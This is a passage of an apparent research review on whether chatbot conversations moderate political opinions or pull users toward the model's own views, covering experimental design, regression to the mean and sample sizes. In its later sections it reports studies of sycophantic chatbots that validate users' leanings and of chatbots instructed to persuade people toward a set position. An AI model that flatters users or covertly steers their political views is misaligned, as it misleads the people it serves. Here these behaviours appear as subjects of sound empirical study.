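The specialists' view is harder to separate from the model's, because developers train models to give accurate answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant discussed one of six economic policy topics on which they disagreed with the consensus among academic economists. That design suits a study of persuasion, but if ChatGPT shares the consensus, participants who moved toward the consensus could have learned some economics or adopted the model's position. Researchers can tell these apart by using issues where models and specialists disagree, or a version of the model that argues against the specialists.

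The meaning of a scale's midpoint depends on how researchers word the question. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had "not gone far enough" (0) or "gone too far" (10), so the midpoint meant things were about right. A researcher could give half the participants a scale with current policy at 5 and the other half a scale with it at 3. If both groups gather at 5, they are choosing the midpoint regardless of which policy it represents.

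### The groups to compare

| Group | What participants do | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic conversation | Talk to the chatbot about something unrelated | Shows how answers change when nobody discusses the issue |
| Static text | Read a text that takes the model's position | Shows whether conversation adds anything to the content |
| Ordinary chatbot | Discuss the issue with the unmodified product | Shows the effect on ordinary users |
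| Version at 2 and version at 8 | Discuss the issue with a chatbot that holds one of these positions | Shows whether the fixed point moves with the model |

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It included an off-topic group, whose members discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The study used three topics so that the results wouldn't depend on one arbitrary choice. Belief fell by 1.4 points out of 100 in the off-topic group and by 14.6 points among people who discussed their conspiracy theory, so very little of the larger fall would have happened without that discussion.

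*DeliberationBench* (2026), which also had an off-topic group, gave a less clear answer. Polarization rose significantly from the first measurement to the second among people who discussed political issues (p < 0.01), but the difference from the off-topic group wasn't significant (p = 0.07). A before-and-after comparison alone would have overstated the evidence.

A comparison group that reads a static text can show how much of the effect comes from the content. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, a single tailored message from the AI had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. If the same is true of political opinions, a newspaper column with equally relevant arguments might pull its readers nearly as strongly. A chatbot would then differ from the column mainly in how many people receive text from the same source.

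A chatbot told to be neutral can't replace the off-topic group. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a political test, but it still moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. The liberal version seemed to have no effect because the neutral group it was compared with had also moved.

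*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment comparing people who have no access to a designated chatbot, people who use it freely, and people who use it with instructions to present several perspectives. If polarization fell in both groups of users, that would count as support for moderation. But a chatbot that drew everyone toward 7 could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't include versions of the chatbot at different positions, which would help separate the two explanations.

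### Varying the model's position

Suppose the population's average is 4 and a conversation moves people 10% of the way toward either the midpoint, 5, or the model's position. If they move toward the midpoint, the average rises by 0.1 whether they talk to the version at 2 or the version at 8. If they move toward the model, the average falls by 0.2 with the version at 2 and rises by 0.4 with the version at 8.

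This comparison is the most informative because the groups differ only in the chatbot's position. They have the same midpoint, public average, specialists' view and question wording, so none of these can explain why the groups' average opinions move in opposite directions.

The two versions of the chatbot should be on opposite sides of both the midpoint and the population's average. If they were at 7 and 9 instead, the average would rise in both groups, by 0.3 and 0.5, and a skeptic could say that both versions moderated people and one was more effective.

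Moderation and a pull toward the model can also happen together. If a conversation moves people 5% of the way to the midpoint and 5% of the way to the model, the fixed points are 3.5 for the version at 2 and 6.5 for the version at 8. They are three points apart, while the versions are six points apart, so half of the total pull is toward the model. In general,

share of the pull that is toward the model = distance between the fixed points / distance between the versions' positions

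This formula assumes that both versions have the same mixture of pulls.

Making two versions of a chatbot that differ only in position is difficult. Frantzi and colleagues told GPT-4o to support one view of feminism or the opposite view and to maintain its stance "if tenable", without telling it to persuade anyone. It addressed the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 25% when it argued that feminism had gone too far, and in that version it changed the subject more often. A smaller shift among users who talked to the second version could therefore reflect worse arguments.

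Aldahoul and colleagues instead chose models that already differed, taking them for each of four topics from the liberal and conservative ends of their own measurements. They told some models to argue for a side and the others only to stay on topic. Models from different companies also differ in style and quality, so this method has a similar weakness, but agreement between the two methods would be convincing. Only the models told to argue for a side had a detectable influence, so a study also needs models without that instruction to avoid exaggerating the effect of ordinary products.

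The chatbot's position also has to be the same for everyone in a group. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the chatbot's stance depended on the participant's. A Democrat might talk to a Republican chatbot that shared the Democrat's opinion. This design works well for studying how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other, but it gives participants no common position to converge on.

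### Regression to the mean

If people answer the immigration question twice and nothing happens in between, those who first answered 9 will give lower answers on average the second time, because some of them were careless or in an unusual mood the first time. For the same reason, people who first answered 1 tend to give higher second answers. This pattern is called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes Francis Galton's discovery that tall parents have children shorter than themselves on average, and short parents have taller ones.

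Galton's fallacy is to conclude from regression toward the mean that a population is becoming more alike. Quah (1993) showed in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* that economists' tests for beta-convergence, the tendency of poorer regions to grow faster, are open to this mistake.

A control group's first answers might have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, with a slope of 0.85 between first and second answers. The standard deviation is still 3 the second time, even though the slope looks like a 15% pull toward 4. New errors spread the answers out as much as the loss of the old errors brings them together.

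Now suppose that people who discuss immigration with a chatbot have a slope of 0.75 and that their average rises by 0.3. The usual formula puts the fixed point at

4 + 0.3/(1 − 0.75) = 5.2

This is close to the midpoint, so the researcher would probably report moderation. But much of the apparent pull also occurs in the control group, which didn't discuss immigration.

Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, derive how measurement error affects the slope. In terms of first and second answers, the observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the variance in first answers that reflects real differences between people. If real opinions in the control group don't change, that group's slope estimates this share. Dividing by it gives

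corrected slope = 0.75/0.85 = 0.882

corrected fixed point = 4 + 0.3/(1 − 0.882) ≈ 6.55

The true pull is about 12%, and people are converging on a point well to the right of the midpoint. A model whose own view is at 6.5 would explain the result. The table shows why the uncorrected estimate is wrong.

| First answer | 1 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average second answer, control group | 1.45 | 4.00 | 5.02 | 6.55 | 8.25 |
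| Average second answer after discussing immigration | 2.05 | 4.30 | 5.20 | 6.55 | 8.05 |
| Effect of the conversation | +0.60 | +0.30 | +0.18 | 0 | −0.20 |

The conversation moved people who first answered 5.2 to the right by 0.18 points. Their second answers still averaged 5.2, but would have averaged 5.02 without the conversation. The conversation had no average effect on people who first answered 7. The control group shows that their real opinions average 6.55, so the fixed point is 6.55.

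Measurement error shifts the estimated fixed point toward the population's average opinion. Convergence on the model's view can therefore look like moderation when the midpoint lies between that average and the model's view, as it does here.

*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) describes an experiment in which regression to the mean looked like social influence. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, they were told that a group rating existed but that they wouldn't see it. When they rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved significantly toward the group ratings they hadn't seen. This happened because the computer tended to assign lower group ratings to faces the students had first rated high, and higher group ratings to faces they had first rated low. The effect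 disappeared when Yu and Chen adjusted for the initial ratings.

The correction makes estimates less precise. In simulations with 100 subjects, Fontanari and Santos found that the corrected slope had about twice the sampling variance of the uncorrected one. They recommend comparing the uncorrected slope with the slope expected from measurement error alone. In a randomized experiment, this means first testing whether 0.75 differs from 0.85. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, whose second answers vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1.6. The corrected fixed point of 6.55 then has a 95% interval of about 5.2 to 9.1, which only just excludes the midpoint.

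The correction also assumes that measurement error affects both groups' answers in the same way. That assumption may fail if control participants remember their first answer and repeat it. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, the slope was 1.02, which shows no sign of regression to the mean. People who have just argued about an issue for ten minutes are probably more likely to reconsider the question. If so, the control group's slope would understate the regression to the mean among people who talked to the chatbot.

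Asking for people's opinions twice before the conversation helps with this problem. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* recommends repeated initial measurements in trials of pain treatments, which patients may enter during a flare-up. In a chatbot study, researchers could ask a week beforehand and again immediately before the conversation. They would group people by the earlier answer and measure change from the later one, so a careless earlier answer couldn't create a false change.

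Asking several questions on the same issue also reduces the error. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used three questions before and after each conversation. If real differences in opinion account for 65% of the variance in answers to one question, they account for about 85% of the variance in the average of three equally reliable questions. Frantzi and colleagues asked only one because they worried that repeated questions would tie participants to their initial position. Asking some of the questions a week earlier would reduce this risk.

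### Scale limits, politeness, panels and dropouts

Someone who starts at 10 on a 0-to-10 scale can't move further right. This limit can hide a pull toward a model whose views are near the end of the scale. Fisher and colleagues found that their conservative chatbot did not significantly change Republicans' support for conservative topics, probably because many already agreed strongly. Frantzi and colleagues found that 16% of final answers were at 0 or 10. They repeated their analysis without people who started near the ends, and again with a statistical model designed for bounded scales. Most of their results held, but in the bounded statistical model, people further from the ordinary chatbot's view no longer moved significantly more than others.

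Researchers can create a similar problem by admitting only people with certain opinions. Costello and colleagues studied people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or higher out of 100. In one group, the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 15.6 to 24.6. Initial ratings had to be in the upper half of the scale, while final ratings could fall anywhere. The restriction was reasonable for a study of how to correct false beliefs, but a study of the spread of opinion has to recruit people from the whole scale.

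Politeness is a particular problem when participants talk to versions with different positions. If they politely report opinions closer to their chatbot's position than the ones they hold, answers will move down among people who talked to the version at 2 and up among people who talked to the version at 8. The fixed point will then seem to follow the model even though nobody's opinion has changed.

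Researchers can make the purpose of the study harder to guess. Frantzi and colleagues placed their question alongside others about social media and climate change. Aldahoul and colleagues didn't tell participants which model they were using or what position it held. Costello and colleagues instead told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 in the standard one, a difference well within the margin of error. This is some evidence that knowing the aim doesn't inflate the effect much. The best check is to ask participants for their opinions again weeks later, in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot.

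Participants shouldn't learn about the chatbot's lean until the study is over, because knowing it can change how much the chatbot persuades them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

Online panels also differ from the public. Frantzi and colleagues recruited by political affiliation, but 49% of their participants supported Labour, compared with 35% of voters at the 2024 election. A panel whose average opinion differs from the public's gives the wrong mean shift, even if its members respond to the chatbot as the public would. If a chatbot moves everyone 10% of the way toward 7, a panel that averages 3 shifts by 0.4, while a public that averages 5 shifts by only 0.2.

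The fitted line transfers better because it predicts the change at each starting opinion, so researchers can apply it to the distribution of opinions in a national survey. This works only if panel members respond like other people with the same opinion, which isn't certain. In three experiments that Costello and colleagues combined, the effect grew by about 2 points out of 100 for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. If people who join online panels trust AI more than others do, the experiments will overstate the pull.

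Dropouts can make opinions appear to converge. Suppose the four people at 1, 3, 7 and 9 talk to a chatbot at 8, and the person at 1 gets annoyed and leaves. Even if nobody changes their mind, the average rises from 5 to 6.3 and the standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 2.5, about as much as it would with a 20% pull.

Frantzi and colleagues lost 29% of the people who passed their first attention check, mostly before any conversation, and blamed technical problems. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of those who had a full conversation about their conspiracy theory but 0.8% of those who read a single message. They repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their initial belief, and the estimated effect barely changed. Researchers should run the same check on their estimates of the spread and the fixed point.

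Some participants stay but ignore the chatbot. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded 391 conversations where the participant wrote nothing. They kept these in the main analysis because excluding them could undo the balance between groups that random assignment created. They also hid a word in the survey to catch people who pasted in answers from another chatbot, and excluded 45 participants this way. In a long field experiment, control participants may use other chatbots on their own, which makes the groups more similar and the effect harder to detect.

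### How many people a study needs

With 80% power, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For two independent groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is approximately

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation/difference in averages)²

Detecting a mean shift of 0.3 when the standard deviation is 3 takes 15.7 × (3/0.3)² ≈ 1,600 people per group. If opinions follow a bell curve, the same formula works for a change in the standard deviation, with 7.85 in place of 15.7. Detecting a fall from 3 to 2.9 takes 7.85 × (3/0.1)² ≈ 7,000 people per group.

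A change in spread is easier to detect than an equally large change in the average, but studies of spread need more people because the changes are often small. The roughly 700 people per group mentioned earlier are enough if a 10% pull is all that affects the spread. But if individual reactions to the conversation vary by about a point, that variation offsets most of the reduction in spread, and the standard deviation ends at 2.9.

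Adjusting for people's first answers makes a study much more efficient. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.85 between first and second answers.

| Effect to detect | People per group, second answers only | People per group, adjusted for first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages with the versions at 2 and 8 differ by 0.6 | 400 | 110 |
| Average moves by 0.3 compared with the control group | 1,600 | 440 |
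| Version at 2 lowers the average by 0.2 compared with the control group | 3,500 | 980 |
| Standard deviation is 2.9 instead of 3 | 7,000 | 3,300 |

Comparing the two versions of the chatbot is the most informative test and needs the fewest participants. If each version pulls people 10% of the way toward its own position, and those positions are six points apart, the group averages will differ by 0.6 points, which a few hundred people per group are enough to detect. Showing that the version at 2 pulls the average down on its own takes about a thousand, even after adjusting for people's first answers. By contrast, the proposed six-month experiment would have 600 to 900 participants in three groups. Without that adjustment, it could reliably detect a fall in the standard deviation from 3 to about 2.5, but not a much smaller one.

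Adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups' starting averages, a problem that *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* describes in medical trials. Suppose the control group starts at 4 and the chatbot group at 3.8, the conversation has no effect, and the slope is 0.85. The control group ends at 4 and the chatbot group at 3.83. Comparing final answers suggests that the chatbot moved people down by 0.17, and comparing changes suggests that it moved them up by 0.03. Adjusting for first answers gives the correct effect of zero.

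A study can collect more data by asking each participant about several issues. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a separate condition on each of four topics, so 1,523 people contributed 6,072 answers. Because one person's answers tend to be similar, this provides less information than asking four times as many people about one topic each. A conversation about immigration may also affect someone's views on policing. Testing two versions of the chatbot on the same person and issue would be riskier, because the first conversation might still be affecting the person's views during the second.

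### Reading the results

Researchers should register their main measures and the smallest effect that would matter in advance. Aldahoul and colleagues did both, which lets readers distinguish a negligible effect from an uncertain one. The table uses the example with a midpoint of 5, a public average of 4, specialists at 3 and versions of the chatbot at 2 and 8. All fixed points are corrected for regression to the mean.

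| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The fixed point is near 2 with one version and near 8 with the other | The conversation pulls people toward the model's position |
| The fixed point is near 5 with both versions, and also on issues where the public average is different | The conversation makes people more moderate |
| The fixed point is near 4 with both versions | People move toward the public average, or some measurement error remains |
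| The fixed point is near 3 with both versions | People move toward the specialists' view, perhaps because they learn facts |
| The fixed points follow the versions only part of the way, such as 3.5 and 6.5 | Both explanations are partly right, and here each accounts for half of the pull |
| Democrats and Republicans have different fixed points with the same version | The chatbot may be adapting to users, or each party may be following its own cues |
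| A static text has the same effect as the conversation | The content explains the effect, and the conversation adds little |
| The fixed points follow the versions at first, but not in a later survey | The answers were polite, or the change was short-lived |
| The average follows the versions, but the slope is the same as in the control group | Neither explanation: the model persuades people in its direction, but they don't converge |
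| The average and the slope match the control group, and the intervals exclude any effect that would matter | Neither explanation: the conversation has no meaningful effect on opinions |
| The average and the slope match the control group, but the intervals are wide | The study is too small to decide |

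## What experiments with single conversations show

Two large experiments with ordinary chatbots differed on whether a conversation brings people's views closer together. In one, the spread of political opinions rose slightly. In the other, people who had leaned in opposite directions made decisions about a fifth closer together than they would have made alone. Neither research team measured the models' own positions on the questions, so any pull toward the model can only be inferred from how people's opinions or decisions changed.

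### Deliberative polls as a standard

People who disagree about politics rarely agree on which influences on opinion are good. *DeliberationBench* avoids this problem by comparing chatbots with the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. Fishkin's aim is to learn what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

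This standard is attractive because people only have to accept the procedure. If deliberation and talking to a chatbot both raise support for a wealth tax, that counts in the chatbot's favour whatever anyone thinks of wealth taxes.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials and experts, and any slant in that choice becomes part of the standard. The idea comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Half of their twelve topics concern how chatbots should behave. A chatbot that informs people better than a poll does might score badly for differing from it, so the researchers advise against training models to match the polls.

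A more important limit for telling moderation from a pull toward the model is that the benchmark compares only average shifts, which don't show whether people converged. If deliberation moves people left on most issues, a chatbot that pulls them toward its own left-leaning views will score well.

### What happened to the spread of political opinions

The experiment randomly assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of the twelve topics, which covered 65 policy proposals, and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. In the political conversations, the model's only instruction was to keep its name and maker secret. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

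Individual opinions moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political proposals and 1.30 points for the proposals about chatbots. The average shift on each proposal correlated with the shift in the earlier polls (p = 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for those about chatbots). This correlation did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so it was due to the content of the discussion.

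The spread and the party gap behaved differently.

| Change from before to after | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, proposals about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 (p = 0.02) | +0.03 (p = 0.71) |

The rise in the standard deviation wasn't significant when compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that chatbots make people disagree more. The experiment gives much better evidence that chatbots didn't bring people's views together as the polls had. The change of 0.03 in the party gap (p = 0.71) implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.19, which excludes the fall of 0.31 in the polls.

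A pull can coexist with a rising spread, and the published figures give a rough idea of the slope, through the identity

slope = (variance before + variance after − variance of the changes)/(2 × variance before)

Suppose the standard deviation rose from 3 to 3.11. The researchers report the average size of the changes but not their standard deviation, which could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2. The slope is 0.96 at 1.2 and 0.82 at 2, so the apparent pull is between 4% and 18%. Some of that pull is probably regression to the mean.

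The six models had very similar effects. Only one of the twelve topics, targets for cutting emissions, showed a significant difference between models (p = 0.01), and it was not significant after correction for running twelve tests. The researchers suggest that a model's particular characteristics may matter less than one might expect. But the 3,066 or so people who discussed their topic were split among 72 combinations of model and topic, with about 43 people in each. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study comparing two groups of 43 will usually detect a difference on a proposal only if it is at least about 0.9 points. If two models' views were six points apart and each pulled people 10% of the way toward its own view, their effects would differ by only 0.6 points.

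The models may also have had similar positions already, as earlier research on their political biases suggests. If so, even models that pulled people toward their own views would move them toward much the same positions, and we couldn't tell which explanation is right from the lack of differences between models.

### What the public data could still reveal

*DeliberationBench* reports the mean shift, the change in spread and the party gap, and it includes an off-topic control group. It does not report the slope, the fixed point or the models' own positions. Its data and code are public, so others could estimate the slope and the fixed point. Anyone could also find the models' positions by asking them the 65 questions, provided the same versions are still available.

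Separate fixed points for each proposal would be too imprecise, since only about 250 people discussed each topic. A better approach is to combine the proposals. Suppose a conversation moves people partly toward the midpoint, 5, and partly toward the model's position, M. The change for someone who starts at x is then

change = (pull toward midpoint) × (5 − x) + (pull toward model) × (M − x)

The midpoint is the same for every proposal but M varies, so a regression of the change on x and M can separate the two pulls. The coefficient on M is the pull toward the model, and the coefficient on x is the negative of the total pull. If the total pull is 10% and the coefficient on M is 0.04, two fifths of the pull is toward the model. The same regression in the travel group would show how much of the total pull is regression to the mean.

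This would be less convincing than random assignment to versions at 2 and 8, because the facts may also support a proposal that models favour. But it would cost almost nothing compared with a new experiment.

### Unfamiliar decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied choices instead of political opinions. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30 taken from earlier economics research. In one task, people had $3 and decided how much of it to send to a stranger. In others, they estimated a tax bill, forecast share prices or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

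Participants read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending little or a substantial amount. They then either decided straight away, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

In the table, 0 is the average choice of people who leaned "down" and decided without a chatbot. One unit is one standard deviation of the choices people made without a chatbot.

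| | Leaned down | Leaned up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 1.028 | 1.028 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.103 | 0.915 | 0.812 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 0.021 | 1.016 | 0.995 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the 1.028 gap between the two groups by 0.216. Conlon and Schwardmann don't report a pull or a fixed point, but both can be calculated from their results. The pull is 0.216/1.028, or about 21%. People who leaned down moved up by 0.103, so the fixed point is at 0.103/0.21 = 0.49. The midpoint between the two groups is at 0.51. People therefore moved about a fifth of the way toward a point almost midway between the groups.

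Regression to the mean can't explain this, because people were randomly assigned to talk to the chatbot or not. A weakness of the estimate is that three of the tasks offered only two options, and any random switching between two options brings the groups' averages together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was best, the estimated effect fell to 0.134 standard deviations, which would put the pull nearer 13%.

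Averaging over 30 tasks would put the fixed point near the middle even if people were following the model, so its position is weaker evidence for moderation than it looks. For example, in two tasks on a scale from 0 to 10, people who lean down might choose 3 and people who lean up might choose 7. If the model's own answer is 8 in one task and 2 in the other, and everyone moves 20% of the way toward it, the average answers of the two groups move toward the middle, from 3 to 3.4 and from 7 to 6.6.

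| | Leaned down | Leaned up |
|---|---|---|
| Task where the model's answer is 8 | 3 → 4.0 | 7 → 7.2 |
| Task where the model's answer is 2 | 3 → 2.8 | 7 → 6.0 |
| Average of both tasks | 3 → 3.4 | 7 → 6.6 |

Going by the averages, the model seems to pull opinions 20% toward 5, a position it never took. In the real experiment, "up" meant giving more in one task and working more in another, so we have no reason to expect the model's answers to fall on the same side every time.

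A researcher could have GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o complete the tasks and check whether people moved toward the models' answers. Analyzing each task separately wouldn't be enough, because with about 170 people per task in each condition, the standard error of the change in the gap is around 0.19, nearly as large as the average effect. The combined regression proposed for the political data would work here too.

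### From a smaller gap to a smaller spread

Conlon and Schwardmann call the gap between the two leaning groups "polarization", but they note that when leanings are skewed, this gap can move in the opposite direction from polarization in the whole population. For example, if nine people lean down and one leans up, the nine might choose 1, 3 and 5, three people each, and the tenth might choose 7. After a conversation, the nine choose 2, 3 and 4, again three people each, and the tenth chooses 8. The gap between the groups' average choices grows from 4 to 5, but the standard deviation of all ten choices falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

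This can happen because the variance in a population has two parts:

variance = variance within the groups + p(1 − p) × gap²

p is the share of people who lean up. If the two groups are equal in size, the weight on the gap is 0.25. If one group is nine times the size of the other, the weight falls to 0.09, so changes inside the larger group dominate. In most of the 30 tasks, the groups were close to equal in size, which makes a reversal less likely.

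The formula also shows that narrowing the gap may reduce the overall spread very little. With equal groups and a gap of 1.028 standard deviations, the gap accounts for about 26% of the variance. Reducing the gap by 21% lowers the overall standard deviation by 5% if the spread within each group stays the same. If the standard deviation within each group rises by about 7%, the overall spread doesn't fall. Since Conlon and Schwardmann don't report the spread of final choices, their result is compatible with a small fall, no change or a small rise in overall spread.

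### Sycophancy

The ordinary chatbot in these tasks was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it was more likely to agree with users than to disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of such a chatbot, and 82% expected it to push the two groups further apart.

One reason it didn't may be that the other 38% of considerations were more useful. Someone who leans toward sending money has probably thought of the reasons for doing so and overlooked some of the reasons against. People who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were more confident that they had chosen well. Longer thinking time doesn't explain the result, because the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer.

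But the pull fell from 21% to about 3% in the more sycophantic version, where 77% of considerations supported the user. Across tasks and versions, each additional percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with a gap 0.011 standard deviations wider. At that rate, the chatbot would start to push people's opinions apart once about 80% of considerations supported the user. The 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested were on average about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, so most products seem to be below that level.

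*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, is the main evidence on the other side. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o in the first experiment, and abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5 in the second. In Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the political results, standard models had no effect, while models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite occasionally caused shifts.

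The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both, a more sycophantic chatbot left people further apart than a less sycophantic one did. They differ in the effect of an ordinary chatbot, which brought people closer together on unfamiliar tasks but had no effect on their views about gun control or abortion. If sycophancy pushes people toward the extremes by a similar amount in each case, it would cancel the convergence on the tasks and make views on the political issues more extreme.

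A chatbot has to do more than echo people to make them more extreme. If it offers only supporting arguments, a user at 7 may hear a case for 9 and move to 7.4, while a user at 3 hears a case for 1 and moves to 2.6. The slope of opinions after the conversation against opinions before it is then 1.2. Opinions at 5 stay unchanged, and those on either side move away from 5.

Other attempts to strengthen people's views with a chatbot have failed. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. When the researchers told it to weaken people's views, participants' confidence in those views fell and was still lower up to 21 days later. When they told it to strengthen people's views, confidence didn't rise. Many people are already close to certain about such issues, which leaves less room for an increase. The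 experiment measured confidence, not position, so it can't show whether anyone's position shifted.

### Chatbots with instructions to moderate people

For *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans in December 2024 to rate how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter instructed one GPT-4o chatbot to persuade them to choose 4, which meant keeping support at its current level, and another to make them feel validated in whatever view they held.

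The persuading chatbot reduced people's distance from 4 by 0.39 points, about 20%, compared with the validating one. Walter also gives the averages for liberals and conservatives.

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading chatbot | 4.70 → 4.53 | 2.84 → 2.95 | 1.86 → 1.58 |
| Validating chatbot | 4.77 → 4.83 | 2.97 → 2.99 | 1.80 → 1.84 |

These averages give a slope of 1.58/1.86 = 0.85 and a fixed point of 2.84 + 0.11/0.15 ≈ 3.6, slightly below the chatbot's target. But the fitted line predicts a change of only −0.06 for someone who starts at 4, which is within the sampling error for a group this size, so the result is consistent with a pull toward the target.

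The result is equally consistent with ordinary moderation. The target was 4, the midpoint of the scale, which was also the most popular answer before Walter excluded the people who had chosen it. A pull toward the chatbot's position, a tendency to become less extreme and a drift toward the most common opinion would all move people to 4. Repeating the experiment with a target of 3 or 5 would help distinguish these explanations.

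People also responded unevenly, which the average pull of 15% doesn't show. Of those who talked to the persuading chatbot, about 33% moved closer to 4 and 62% gave exactly the same answer as before. Of those who talked to the validating chatbot, 9% moved closer to 4. A model in which everyone moves a little therefore describes the group's average but not the typical person, whose answer didn't change.

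Walter checked whether the change lasted by inviting the same people to another survey about a month later. He used a different researcher account, a new design and unrelated questions to hide the connection between the two surveys. About 70% took part, and they had responded to the original conversation in much the same way as the full sample. The persuading chatbot's effect was still statistically significant, which makes politeness an unlikely explanation for the change.

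The validating chatbot was meant to strengthen people's opinions, but the gap between liberals and conservatives widened by only 0.04. Every group had a political conversation, so without a baseline we can't tell whether the chatbot caused even that small change.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared three ways of moving people toward the midpoint of a 7-point scale. Distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 among the 287 people who talked to the AI, by 0.10 among those who talked to a person offered a $1 bonus for persuading them, and by 0.24 among those who read a list of arguments. The differences between these groups weren't significant. People enjoyed the AI conversations most, but this didn't make the conversations more persuasive. The AI raised more arguments than the human persuaders, with a median of five compared with three, and people who heard more arguments from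 the AI moderated less. They may have heard more because they were already resisting, so the extra arguments may not have caused this.

### Chatbots that argue against the user

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel report two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants gave their opinions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, and then discussed their most extreme opinion with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against it either bluntly or in a receptive style. In one version of the receptive style, the model acknowledged their views and asked questions. A control group talked to the model about firefighters.

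Extremity fell more among people who had heard counterarguments than in the control group. The difference was about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a 0-to-5 scale of distance from the midpoint. It was not significant in the first experiment alone (p = 0.24), so the conclusion depends on combining the two experiments.

The control group was essential for isolating the effect of the counterarguments. Averaged over everyone, extremity fell by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. If the counterarguments account for about 0.3 of this, the control group, who talked about firefighters, must also have become 0.3 or 0.4 points less extreme. This is probably regression to the mean, made stronger by choosing each person's most extreme answer out of four.

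Hruschka and Appel's experiment can't reveal a pull toward a model's position, because the chatbot argued against each person's view on gun control instead of holding a fixed position. If people at 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 each move a tenth of the way toward the opposite end, they end up at 1.9 and 8.1, just as if they were converging on 5. Hruschka and Appel measured how far opinions were from the midpoint, but not their average, spread or fixed point.

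The receptive style, combined with questions, made people warmer toward those who disagreed with them, but it had no detectable advantage over bluntness in changing people's own positions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of supporting and opposing arguments predicted people's decisions better than agreement or flattery did. A chatbot's friendly tone may therefore be less of a problem than its choice of arguments.

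### Chatbots that take a side

Fisher and colleagues come closest to the design in which different groups talk to versions with different positions, since they used liberal and conservative versions of one model. They asked participants for their opinions and also had each one act as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. The table shows how each service's share of the budget changed, in percentage points, for participants who worked with a version of the opposite political leaning.

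| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative version | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal version | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

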